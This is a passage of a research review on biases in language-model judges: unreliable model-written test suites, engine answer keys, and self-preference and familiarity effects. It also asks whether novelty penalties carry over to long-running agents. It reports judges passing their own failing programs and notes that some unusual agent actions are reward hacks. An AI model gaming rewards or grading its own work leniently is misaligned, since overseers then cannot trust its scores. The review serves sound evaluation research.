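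The test suites written by four Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct programs. Chen and colleagues report that the suites caught 94 to 99.8% of the wrong programs, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because a suite that rejects almost everything will also catch most wrong programs. The same models did much better when they judged the programs directly, scoring 0.74 to 0.90 on F1, the measure used earlier for chess commentary, while their test suites scored 0.31 to 0.59 on the same programs. Using such a suite to grade a judge would mean checking the judge against a less reliable standard.

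The most common fault was a wrong expected output. In a closer study of 164 test suites written by one Qwen model, only 15 crashed. Another 115 ran properly but marked the benchmark's own reference solution wrong, because the model had miscalculated the correct output or invented a requirement.

Running each suite on a program known to be correct, and discarding the suite if that program fails, removes most of the damage. The table shows the results.

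| Model that wrote the tests | Correct programs accepted, all suites | Suites that survive the filter | Correct programs rejected by surviving suites | Wrong programs caught by surviving suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% | 35% | 4.3% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 20% | 5.1% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29% | 27% | 2.5% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 39% | 1.4% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 13% | 0.0% | 86% |
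| Mistral-7B | 5% | 5% | 0.0% | 54% |

False rejections fall to about 5% or less, but the experimenter loses 61 to 95% of the suites. The remaining suites from the weakest model also miss many wrong programs, and a quarter of those suites accept every program.

Many of the discarded suites can be repaired. Chen and colleagues kept the model's inputs and replaced each wrong expected output with the known-correct program's output. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%, and those suites still caught 95% of the wrong programs. The suites that remained unusable all required an error on inputs that the task never mentioned.

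The filter and the repair share a weakness when solutions are unusual. The known-correct program is normally the standard solution, so passing the filter shows only that a test suite accepts that solution. The repair goes further by copying the program's behaviour into the tests. In the example with pairs of numbers, it would make "6 and 4" the only acceptable answer.

The programs in the original pool and many of the test suites came from Qwen models. When the researchers substituted 1,781 verified programs from three other model families, false rejections by the filtered Qwen2.5-14B suites rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. For the repaired Mistral-7B suites, they rose from 5.9% to 16.1%. Every program in both pools had passed the thorough suite, so the researchers attribute the increase to style. They concluded that the tests depended on incidental features of one way of writing the solution. This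 is the closest measurement so far of an answer key rejecting unfamiliar correct programs more often than familiar ones. However, the pools differ in which models wrote the programs, and nobody grouped the programs by algorithm.

Newer models have not reliably solved the problem. With low-effort reasoning on a subset of 80 tasks, the share of correct programs accepted by Claude Opus 4.8's test suites rose from 49% to 79%, but GPT-5.1's suites did not improve (39% without reasoning and 32% with it). Experimenters also can't count on a model to find missing correct answers by reading the key. In another part of the study, models reviewing lists of acceptable answers noticed a planted wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing right one.

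For a study of unusual algorithms, the filter should therefore use several known-correct programs with different methods. The experimenter could write a slow program that tries every possibility, run it on small inputs, and compare its results with those of an unusual program. This tests the unusual program without relying on the standard method. The comparison should accept any right answer when a task has several.

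### What chess engines miss

An engine's evaluation depends on how far it has searched, and unusual good moves often need the most search. The engines in Zaidi and Guerzhoy's study underrated the moves that people called brilliant early in the search. If an answer key came from an engine that was stopped too early, it would label some of these moves bad, and a judge that undervalued them would be scored as correct.

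Some engines also search unusual moves less. The neural network in Leela Chess Zero estimates which moves are promising and directs the search towards them. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a puzzle where a surprising sacrifice is part of a forced checkmate. After searching 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate, and had spent 92.5% of its search on one other move and only 7.4% on the check that starts the winning line. Stockfish, which searches more broadly and much faster, found it after about 500 million positions. This is a single, extreme puzzle, but it shows how an engine can also have something like a novelty penalty.

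Shallow search can also make the opposite mistake. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) evaluated the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. None of the three positions that looked most favourable after a search to depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20. Choosing the positions with the highest scores had partly selected for the engine's errors. An experimenter who searches through thousands of rare moves for the few that an engine rates highly would also select for such errors. Some of the chosen moves would be worse than the answer key indicates, and a judge that correctly gave them lower scores would appear to penalise novelty.

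Researchers can estimate the size of ordinary engine errors without knowing a position's true value. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* compared scores for pairs of positions that should have equal values, such as those before and after the only legal move. Leela examined 400 positions for each evaluation, and the researchers gave Stockfish 15.1 enough search to play at the same strength. The table shows the differences between scores on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 100 (a certain win).

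| Comparison | Leela: differs by more than 2.5 points | Leela: by more than 12.5 | Stockfish: by more than 2.5 | Stockfish: by more than 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or mirrored (no pawns) | 20.2% | 0.6% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Before and after the engine's chosen move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 25.6% | 5.1% |
| Before and after a forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | 25.0% | 4.7% |

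(The two engines convert their evaluations to this scale differently, so the columns don't show which one is more accurate.)

The protocol for testing chess judges matched moves to within 2 points, but at these search settings an engine's own estimates can often differ by more than that. Large errors are rare but occur in real games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move while giving Black a 68% chance of winning, and its estimate fell to 0% once the move was made.

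More search helps, though slowly. When Leela examined eight times as many positions, the share of chosen moves that shifted the score by more than 2.5 points fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring about Stockfish. It repeated an earlier consistency study that, as Hu and colleagues note, had searched only ten half-moves ahead. With realistic positions and deeper searches, most of the inconsistencies disappeared, and beyond a certain depth the checks no longer revealed any. Consistent scores can still be wrong, because an engine that undervalues a sacrifice may undervalue it equally on a mirrored board.

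### A better key for chess

The basic remedy is to search deeply and require the result to stay stable as the search deepens. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) used Stockfish 18 to find level positions, increasing the search depth in steps from 12 to 28. A position qualified if its final score was within 10 centipawns of zero and the scores at the last three depths agreed within 50 centipawns. Of the 7,465 positions that had passed a quick screening, 1,661 qualified.

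A study of novelty bias would need a tighter rule. In a level position, 50 centipawns is worth about 4.6 points of win probability, more than twice the 2-point margin. The last three scores should agree within about 20 centipawns, preferably less. The experimenter should also run a separate search of equal size on the position after each move. Otherwise, most of the search may go to the move the engine already rates higher, and little to the rare one.

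Using both Stockfish and Leela makes the answer key less likely to misjudge an unusual move, because the two engines select moves to search in different ways. If they disagree about a move, the experimenter can search further or drop the pair. But dropping many pairs would remove the moves whose merits are hardest to see, so the study should report how many common and rare moves it dropped.

Endgame tablebases provide an exact answer key for positions with only a few pieces. As *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains, a tablebase gives the result of perfect play, so a move is an error if it turns a forced win into a draw or loss, or a forced draw into a loss. Tablebases can't evaluate middlegames, where most of the interesting sacrifices occur, but they can test the engine that evaluates the rest of the sample. The experimenter would divide winning moves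 from tablebase positions into common and rare ones, then check how often the engine undervalues each kind at the planned search depth. If it undervalues the rare ones more often, the key is biased against them, at least in endgames.

### Right answers that a judge may reasonably reject

A key can also pass an unusual solution that a careful judge is right to reject. In coding, this happens when tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of all tasks in the audit of SWE-bench Pro, weak tests were the problem that engineers selected most often. In mathematics and science, it happens when the key checks only the final answer.

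In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry that reached the correct answer by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or generalising from a few cases. A panel of language models flagged shortcuts in 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that matched the key, depending on the model that wrote them. Shortcuts were rare on textbook problems and much more common on the hardest ones.

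Shortcuts could easily make a fair judge look biased against unusual solutions. Suppose 100 unusual and 100 conventional solutions all reach the right final answer, but 30 of the unusual ones and 5 of the conventional ones rest on a guess. A judge that rejects only the guesses has assessed all 200 correctly. If we score the judge against the final answers alone, though, its false-negative rate is 30% for unusual solutions and 5% for conventional ones.

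Ren and colleagues count a solution as a shortcut only if it bypasses the reasoning the problem is meant to test and also fails to establish the answer independently. Differing from the reference solution is not enough. For example, trying possible roots of an equation is legitimate if the solver covers every possibility, but stopping at the first candidate that fits one condition is not.

In practice, it can be difficult to tell a shortcut from a valid solution. One of Ren and colleagues' examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root, tested numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. Yet every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so finding six consecutive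 primes with that product proves the answer. A judge that rejected this solution would be rejecting a valid but unintended method.

Their labels therefore can't serve as true values in a test of novelty bias. One expert labelled each of the 300 solutions used to develop and check the panel, so we can't tell how often experts would agree. The panel matched those labels about 75% of the time, missing 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 17% of the legitimate solutions. It would be useful to know how many of the wrongly flagged solutions used uncommon methods.

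The experimenter should ask the judge only about what the key checks. If the key covers only final answers, that means asking only whether the final answer is right. Asking whether the reasoning is valid requires a key that checks the reasoning too, as Lean does for formal proofs. Lean's check is fair to unusual proofs as long as the formal statement correctly expresses the intended problem.

### Finding the key's mistakes

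No key for code or chess will be perfect, so a study should estimate its key's error rate separately for common and rare solutions. Reviewing only the cases where the judge and the key disagree would miss the most damaging errors, which are the ones where both are wrong.

In the second row of the worked example, the 200 unusual programs divide as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
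| Key passes | 68 (all correct) | 2 (both correct) |
| Key fails | 22 (12 correct) | 108 (18 correct) |

Reviewers who checked only the 24 disagreements would find the 12 correct programs that the key failed and the judge accepted. The judge's false-negative rate would then appear to be 2 out of 82, or 2.4%, far below the true 20%. The judge's other errors are among the 108 programs that both the key and the judge rejected. If reviewers examined a random half of these, they would find about 9 correct programs and could estimate that there were 18 in all. Adding the 2 known rejections gives the true rate of 20 out of 100.

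The reviewers need better evidence than their first impression, since they may also distrust unusual solutions. For code, they could compare the unusual program's outputs with those of the slow, exhaustive program on many small inputs. For chess, they could use a much deeper search than the one that produced the original key. These checks take a lot of time, but the study needs them only for a sample of its items.

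## Do judges prefer whatever is familiar to them?

If the answer key is sound and a judge still scores effective unusual actions below equally effective common ones, the penalty could have at least three causes. The judge may give higher scores to text that it can easily predict, whatever the text achieves (the familiarity explanation). It may be unable to work out why the unusual action succeeds (the comprehension explanation). Or it may have learned that unusual actions usually fail, and score them lower when it is unsure (the expectation explanation).

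A judge might reject `solve_b`, the working program that subtracts the smallest running total instead of using the textbook method, for any of three reasons. The familiarity explanation is that its lines are less probable than the textbook ones. The comprehension explanation is that the judge doesn't see why the subtraction gives the right answer. The expectation explanation is that most programs that depart from the textbook method have bugs.

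The judge's treatment of failing programs gives a first clue. In this hypothetical example, the penalty on working programs is 15 percentage points in both of the last two rows:

| | Working programs accepted | Failing programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Common method | 85% | 15% |
| Rare method, judge has trouble following it | 70% | 30% |
| Rare method, judge applies a stricter standard | 70% | 6% |

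As in the test with logic puzzles, a judge that has trouble following rare methods rejects more working programs and accepts more failing ones, while a judge that distrusts rare methods, either because they are unfamiliar or because it expects them to fail, accepts fewer programs of both kinds. This difference can mislead, because a judge might also reject every program it cannot follow, and its results would then resemble the last row. (The 6% assumes that the judge's impressions follow a normal distribution and separate working programs from failing ones equally well for both methods.)

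### Judges and predictable answers

The familiarity explanation became prominent through research on self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They measured a judge's self-preference as a difference between two rates:

$$P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

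GPT-4 picked its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where people preferred it, but picked the other answer in only 42.5% of the cases where people preferred that one. The difference between these rates gives a bias score of 0.520, where 0 would mean no bias.

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so GPT-4 would usually be right to expect its own answer to be better. If it was often unsure and relied on that expectation, it would choose its own answer too often in the pairs where that answer was worse. This could explain some of its apparent self-preference.

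To test whether familiarity explained the pattern, the researchers computed each judge's perplexity for both answers, given the prompt. They compared how often the judge and the human voters chose an answer at each level of perplexity difference. Four of six openly available judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. Later judges from the Llama family showed a similar preference. The researchers could not test GPT-4 because they had no access to its perplexities.

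Chatbot Arena supplies only people's votes, not true values. If predictable answers were better on average and the votes were noisy, a judge more accurate than the voters would also favour predictable answers more strongly than they did. This explanation seems unlikely for the four older judges, which were weak models, but more plausible for the later Llama models. The researchers also suggest that high-perplexity answers may come from subjects the judge doesn't fully understand. If so, poor comprehension explains part of the effect.

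### Does familiarity explain self-preference?

A judge usually assigns higher probability to text from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for answers from other families, so a typical token was about twice as probable in the first group. Including this difference in a statistical model of the judges' choices reduced the estimated preference for the judge's family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because some third property could make an answer both predictable and highly rated. Adding a variable to this kind of model can also change the other estimates without a causal link.

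Programs with test suites allow a test against true values. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, took 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and had 12 models write solutions and judge one another's work. For each of 5,685 tests, the judge had to say whether a program would pass. The researchers looked at the tests that programs actually failed and compared two error rates:

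$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the judge's own failures that it marks as passes}}{\text{average share for programs from unrelated models}}$$

Eight of the 12 judges showed self-preference, marking their own failures as passes significantly more often than unrelated models' failures. GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often, passing 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures.

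If familiarity explained all of this, the ratio should fall to 1 among programs that are equally predictable to the judge. Pombal and colleagues checked this for nine judges by dividing the programs into quarters by perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.61. A judge's own programs may still have been more predictable than the others in that quarter, so this controls for familiarity only roughly. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own programs for reliable estimates.

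The result also depends on the task. On IFEval, where programs check simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the corresponding ratio was 0.94, statistically indistinguishable from 1. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, it was 1.03. HealthBench has no independent answer key for individual verdicts, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges instead.

Another result from the programming tasks suggests that judges are more lenient when they recognise their own work. When a judge correctly guessed that it had written a program, the ratio was 1.88. When it failed to recognise its own program, the ratio was 0.72, so it was less lenient towards that program than towards unrelated models' work.

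A model may also miss a bug in its own program because it misreads the task when judging, just as it did when writing the program. This could explain why GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 5 and 12 when the researchers compared it with one strong rival at a time and used only tests that both models' programs had failed. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 as a judge is likely to repeat the mistake that made its own program fail.

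These ratios cover failing programs that judges accept, but a study of novelty also has to cover working programs that judges reject. Because the ratios compare a judge's own programs with others of similar predictability, they can't show whether judges favour predictable programs in general. A judge could prefer its own programs for reasons other than familiarity and still penalise unfamiliar programs, regardless of who wrote them.

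### Familiar ideas in identical wording

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models select story ingredients instead of writing stories. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200, which described events, characters, settings and styles. The models' preferences were distinct enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

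All ten models then judged all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told their source. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, but other judges also scored many of those selections highly. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each selector's general quality, the advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.181 points, which was statistically significant. It fell to 0.003 points when two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores were excluded. When the analysis let self-preference vary between judges, the average effect was not significant even with all ten included, though the judges differed considerably.

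Because the sentences were identical for everyone, this experiment tests the effect of familiar ideas more than that of familiar wording. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should have led judges to favour the kinds of selections they make themselves. The result is reasonable evidence against each judge preferring its own kind of ideas. But stories have no answer key, and the quality adjustment was based on the judges' own scores. If all ten judges undervalued unusual selections, the adjustment would count their shared preference as a difference in quality.

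### Right answers in an unfamiliar language

Translation changes an answer's wording but not whether it is right. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Fairness or Fluency?* to test seven judges on multiple-choice questions with known answers, professionally translated into 14 languages. In one experiment, the judge chose between a right answer and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in a different language. They told the judge to ignore the language.

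A judge that followed those instructions would be equally accurate whichever answer was in English. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, so they sometimes rejected right answers because of their language. When the question was in another language, the preference varied. Aya Expanse almost always favoured English answers, while M-Prometheus, a judge trained for several languages, almost always favoured answers in the question's language.

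Predictability explained only a modest part of the judges' choices. The correlation between a judge's preference for an answer and the answer's perplexity (how hard the judge found it to predict) was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity differences accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in preferences. Zhou, Luo and colleagues plot results for M-Prometheus, which still leaned towards English over Chinese when the perplexity difference was the same. Adding language to the analysis improved predictions of the judges' choices most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

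The correlation could overstate or understate the bias. A judge that knows the right answer will tend to find it more predictable and to choose it, which would produce a correlation even without bias. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style before computing perplexity, but they could not check all the rewritten answers by hand, and errors in them would make perplexity look less important than it is. They also did not examine how reasoning before the verdict might change the correlation.

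### What training adds

If training makes a model write more predictably, it might also teach the model to reward predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following their two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. Training made OLMo-2's writing somewhat more predictable to a model from the other family. The change was larger for Zephyr, at 24 to 25% per token.

Each judge then compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. The researchers estimated how much the probability of picking a story changed with its relative surprisal, holding length fixed. When OLMo-2's original model was asked which story was better, it slightly favoured predictable stories. Its probability of picking a story fell by 0.057 for each additional nat per token, compared with 0.069 for the fully trained model. The average pair differed by 0.40 nats per token, so the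 preference grew from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.8. Zephyr slightly favoured less predictable stories, and training increased that preference.

There were only ten story prompts, so a somewhat larger effect remains possible. The statistical upper limit on how far training moved any judge towards predictable stories is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for pairs with the widest gaps. The result covers only preferences added by training, not any already present in the original model. The judges never read stories by their own family, and both families are small by current standards.

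Stories have no known true value, and the two stories in each pair always came from different stages of training. Judges that seemed to prefer predictable stories could therefore have been preferring stories from later stages, which may have been better in other ways. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to separate these explanations by using a single model to produce stories that differed in predictability but not in quality.

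The researchers couldn't reliably produce stories that were less predictable but still coherent. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, increased surprisal by 0.77 nats per token but made the stories less coherent. In a blind reading of four pairs, the altered stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the ordinary ones all scored 5. The researchers also tried pairing ordinary stories that already differed in predictability, but two of the four less predictable stories in that sample scored 1 and 2.

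The researchers never showed these pairs to a judge, because a preference for the predictable stories could have been correct. Proofs and programs suit this comparison better, because a proof checker or test suite can confirm that a less predictable version still works.

### Comprehension and expectation

Studies of difficult questions support the comprehension explanation. Roytburg and colleagues traced most apparent self-preference to the difficulty of the questions. Chen and colleagues used tasks with known answers and found that judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on questions they were bad at solving themselves. Letting the judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

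An unusual solution could create the same kind of difficulty even on a question the judge can solve. Neither study tested this, because neither sorted the answers by method. The expectation explanation has even less evidence, because none of the studies here measured how often judges think unusual actions work. It is still a strong candidate, because judges would be right in many domains to expect unusual actions to work less often, and a calibrated judge would act on that belief.

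### Labels that change the score

Labelling an answer can also change the score a judge gives it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed judges the same story selections with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". The self-label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of the selection's true source. Six judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's.

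The effect also appeared when the researchers used 90 research proposals with standardised writing. The self-label raised novelty ratings by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12. These experiments had no true values either, but the content was identical, so the differences still show that the label affected the ratings. The researchers say it is unclear whether the effect would occur on tasks with verifiable answers.

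Label effects can vary widely between documents. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated a text on chess 0.77 higher when a label attributed it to a rival model, while Gemini rated an economics text on Cournot competition 0.28 lower under a rival's label. The share of label bias that persisted across documents ranged from 19% for Sonnet to 62% for Argon. An experiment with only one or two documents could therefore misrepresent how a judge generally responds to labels.

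Judges can favor an answer because it is labeled as newer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) told judges that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the dates. They used 100 pairs of explanatory answers from the ELI5 collection and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench collection. The table shows how much more often the judge chose the first answer when it had the newer date than when it had the older one.

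| Judge | Explanatory answers | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 points | 4 points |

For example, GPT-4o chose the first explanatory answer 72% of the time when it carried the 2025 date and 42% when it carried the 1950 date. In their reasons, the judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the dates.

In this study, "new" meant recent, not unconventional. A reader might also have good reason to distrust a scientific explanation from 1950, and the study had no answer key to show whether the preference led to worse choices. Every pair contained both dates, so the results could reflect a bonus for new answers or a penalty for old ones. Still, they show that a judge can favor an answer because its label suggests novelty, even if that judge would mark down an answer with unfamiliar content.

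An experimenter should avoid phrases such as "a novel approach" in the main test. A separate test could measure the phrase's effect by attaching it to half of the common solutions and half of the rare ones. For example, rare solutions might score 10 points lower than common ones without the phrase, and the phrase might raise the score of either kind by 8 points. A test that attached it only to the rare solutions would then show a penalty of 2 points instead of 10.

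### Tests that separate the explanations

Checkable tasks let an experimenter change one possible cause at a time and confirm that the action still works. The explanations predict different changes in the novelty penalty:

| Change to the test | Familiarity | Comprehension | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution in more predictable text | Penalty shrinks | Little change | Little change |
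| Explain why the action can succeed | Little change | Penalty shrinks | Penalty shrinks as the judge becomes surer |
| State that half of the unusual actions work | Little change | Little change | Penalty shrinks |
| Give the same judge more time to reason | Little change | Penalty shrinks | Penalty shrinks as the judge becomes surer |

Rewording works best when the experimenter writes both a common and a rare strategy in two styles, one predictable and one less so. Suppose the judge accepts these shares of the correct solutions:

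| | Predictable wording | Less predictable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common strategy | 88% | 80% |
| Rare strategy | 78% | 70% |

Here 8 points of the drop come from the wording and 10 from the strategy. Familiarity explains the 8 points, provided that the rewording didn't also make the solution harder to read. It might also explain some of the 10, because the judge assigns low probability to some steps of a rare strategy however plainly they are written. The experimenter should measure surprisal under the judge itself, which is possible only if the judge's developer makes its probabilities available.

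To test whether a judge penalizes rare solutions because it doesn't understand them, the experimenter can include an explanation with each solution. In chess, this is the winning continuation, and for a proof it is a short sketch of the main idea. Common and flawed solutions need explanations too, since the extra text could itself raise the scores of the rare ones. A flawed proof can come with a sound sketch of the method it attempts, so the judge still has to check whether the proof carries the method out. If the penalty on rare solutions disappears and the judge still rejects the flawed proofs, it was probably failing to see why the rare method works.

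Test output works differently because it gives the judge evidence of success without an explanation. Showing the result of every test would reveal the true value, so the experimenter should show only a few. Suppose every working program passes these few tests and a quarter of the failing ones do too. A program that passes is then more likely to work, and Bayes' rule says by how much:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1}{0.25} = 4 \times \text{odds before}$$

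The calibrated judge in the earlier example gave probabilities of 0.857 and 0.50 to common and unusual actions that made a favourable impression. After the tests, those should rise to 0.96 and 0.80. The gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.16 but doesn't close, even though the judge has used the evidence perfectly. If only 1% of failing programs passed the tests, the probabilities would be 0.998 and 0.990, leaving almost no gap. A large gap after such strong evidence would count against the expectation explanation.

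It could also mean the judge ignored the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that could inspect a computer system after an agent had moved a database. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had also received a false warning presented as an expert's assessment. It failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave it 0.99. An experimenter should therefore check that test output changes the judge's scores for common programs before interpreting its effect on scores for rare ones.

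Comparing weak and strong judges can also test the comprehension explanation, since a stronger judge should understand more of the unusual solutions. But a stronger model may also assign those solutions a higher probability, as KataGo's newer network did with move 37. Giving one model different amounts of time to reason avoids this problem, because the solution's surprisal under that model stays the same.

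Studies disagree on whether more reasoning reduces judges' bias. It reduced the bias that Chen and colleagues measured, but Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with high reasoning effort, while its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. Such a ratio can rise even when a judge makes fewer mistakes about both its own work and other models' work, if the mistakes about other models' work fall faster. A study of novelty should therefore report the rejection rates for common and rare solutions as well as any ratio between them.

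These comparisons need more items than a test that only looks for a penalty. In the earlier example, detecting a 10-point gap required about 155 pairs. Showing that an explanation removes the gap requires about 230 pairs, if the judge's verdicts before and after the explanation are independent and each kind of one-sided rejection occurs in 5% of pairs afterward. Showing that the explanation halves the gap requires more than 1,000.

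## Do results on checkable tasks hold for long-running agents whose actions cannot be checked?

Developers want language-model judges for work that has no answer key, unlike chess, where an engine scores moves better. Such work includes managing a company's purchasing for a year, planning a research programme or responding to a network intrusion. A judge's penalty on rare but correct programs matters for agents doing this work only if the judge also undervalues their unusual decisions. No known study has tested whether it does.

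### Reasons for and against

The main reason to expect the penalty to carry over is that the judge is the same model and probably has the same habits. *BabelJudge* (2026) holds that other biases already known in judges, such as favouring longer answers, also apply when they compare trajectories (records of the steps an agent took).

Whether a penalty on novel actions carries over from checkable tasks to long-running agents depends on its cause. If the judge favors predictable text, the penalty should appear in every field, because the judge reads every plan as text. If the judge fails to identify why unusual actions work, the penalty should be larger in business or research, where the benefit of a decision may depend on events months away. If the judge underestimates the chance that unusual actions will succeed, the penalty will depend on its estimates in each field, so its scores for rare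 chess moves will be a poor guide to its scores for rare purchasing decisions.

Checkable tasks may also understate the problem. A judge that at first gives a low rating to `solve_b`, the program with the uncommon method, can still trace it line by line and find that it works. It can't do that with a year-long plan, so its initial rating has more influence on its final judgment. Developers also train current models heavily on mathematics and code, using automatic checks that reward any method that gets the right result. This may teach a judge to accept unusual methods in those fields without changing how it rates unusual business plans.

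"Unusual" also means something different in each field. Millions of recorded games show how often people choose a chess move, but no such record exists for a company deciding whether to drop its largest supplier. In security, rarity can itself be evidence of harm. An agent that suddenly copies a file of passwords is probably doing something dangerous, so a penalty for unusual actions that would be unreasonable in chess might be too small. Training also pushes agents toward actions that the judge scores highly, so some of their unusual actions will be reward hacks. The chess test has no equivalent, because no player chose a move to mislead the judge.

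### Factual questions and questions of preference

Ye and colleagues offer some evidence that judges are more biased on tasks that are harder to check. Their 2024 study used one set of 500 mathematics and science questions and another of 439 questions from collections of human preferences. They made the harmless prompt changes described earlier and found that verdicts changed more often on the preference questions. They think this is because one answer was more clearly better on the mathematics and science questions, which left less room for bias.

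But the judges were also less consistent on preference questions when nothing had changed. The table averages the paper's results over its six judges and the biases tested on each set.

| | Factual questions | Preference questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when the judge sees an identical prompt again | 99% | 90% |
| Same verdict after the biasing change | 86% | 78% |
| Difference | 13 points | 12 points |

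The contrast between the factual and preference sets disappears once we allow for ordinary inconsistency. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers tested different biases on each set. They tested emotional tone, which had one of the largest effects, only on the factual set, and fake citations and answer order only on the preference set. A better experiment would apply the same change to both kinds of question. The judges are also old, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are among the strongest of them.

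The study is therefore weak evidence that checkable tasks understate bias. Its explanation is still plausible, and it implies that when a judge can't tell which of two actions is better, even a small bias against unusual actions can decide the verdict.

### Ratings of research ideas

Research planning is one of the uncheckable tasks that developers most want agents to do, and several studies have tested judges on research ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. The conference's reviewers had scored each paper's novelty. Schopf and Färber kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed and converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel).

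In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the 277 ideas in the test portion. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and five of them correctly identified none of the ideas that belonged in category 1 or 5. The models' average errors ranged from 0.8 to 1.0 points. Rating every idea a 3 would have produced an average error of 0.86, so by this measure the models' ratings were hardly better than a constant answer.

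The models' written reasons were much better than their ratings, and covered roughly 60 to 80% of the reviewers' arguments. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about an idea's novelty than their ratings reflect. To use this information, they trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. On smaller, openly available models, the classifier improved on the best alternative method by 22.3% on average. Some of the gain may come from the classifier learning how reviewers use the scale, although models fine-tuned for the task did worse than the classifier.

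These judges rated only how novel each idea was, so their avoidance of extreme ratings doesn't show a bias against original ideas. Recognising novelty and valuing it are separate abilities, as with the commentators on move 37. The reviewers' scores can't serve as true values, because they are opinions formed before anyone knew what the ideas would lead to. The review form also asked about "novelty and significance" together, so the scores don't measure novelty alone.

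If the same caution affected ratings of value, it would move the ratings of good ideas down towards the middle and those of bad ideas up. This would apply to conventional and unconventional ideas alike, so it would not be a novelty penalty.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, the study that found large effects from small changes in wording, has a related limitation. To count as novel, a paper needed reviewers' praise for its originality, acceptance at the conference and a rating in the top tenth of its field. The less novel human-written papers had all been rejected, with ratings in the bottom tenth. The sample therefore fills only two cells of the four-cell design, good unconventional ideas and bad conventional ones. A judge that scored stronger papers higher, regardless of novelty, would appear good at recognising novelty.

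### Agents with known outcomes

Computer tasks are closer to the work of long-running agents, and researchers can often establish whether an agent succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites for shopping, office work and other tasks. Six experts labelled the trajectories as successes or failures. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

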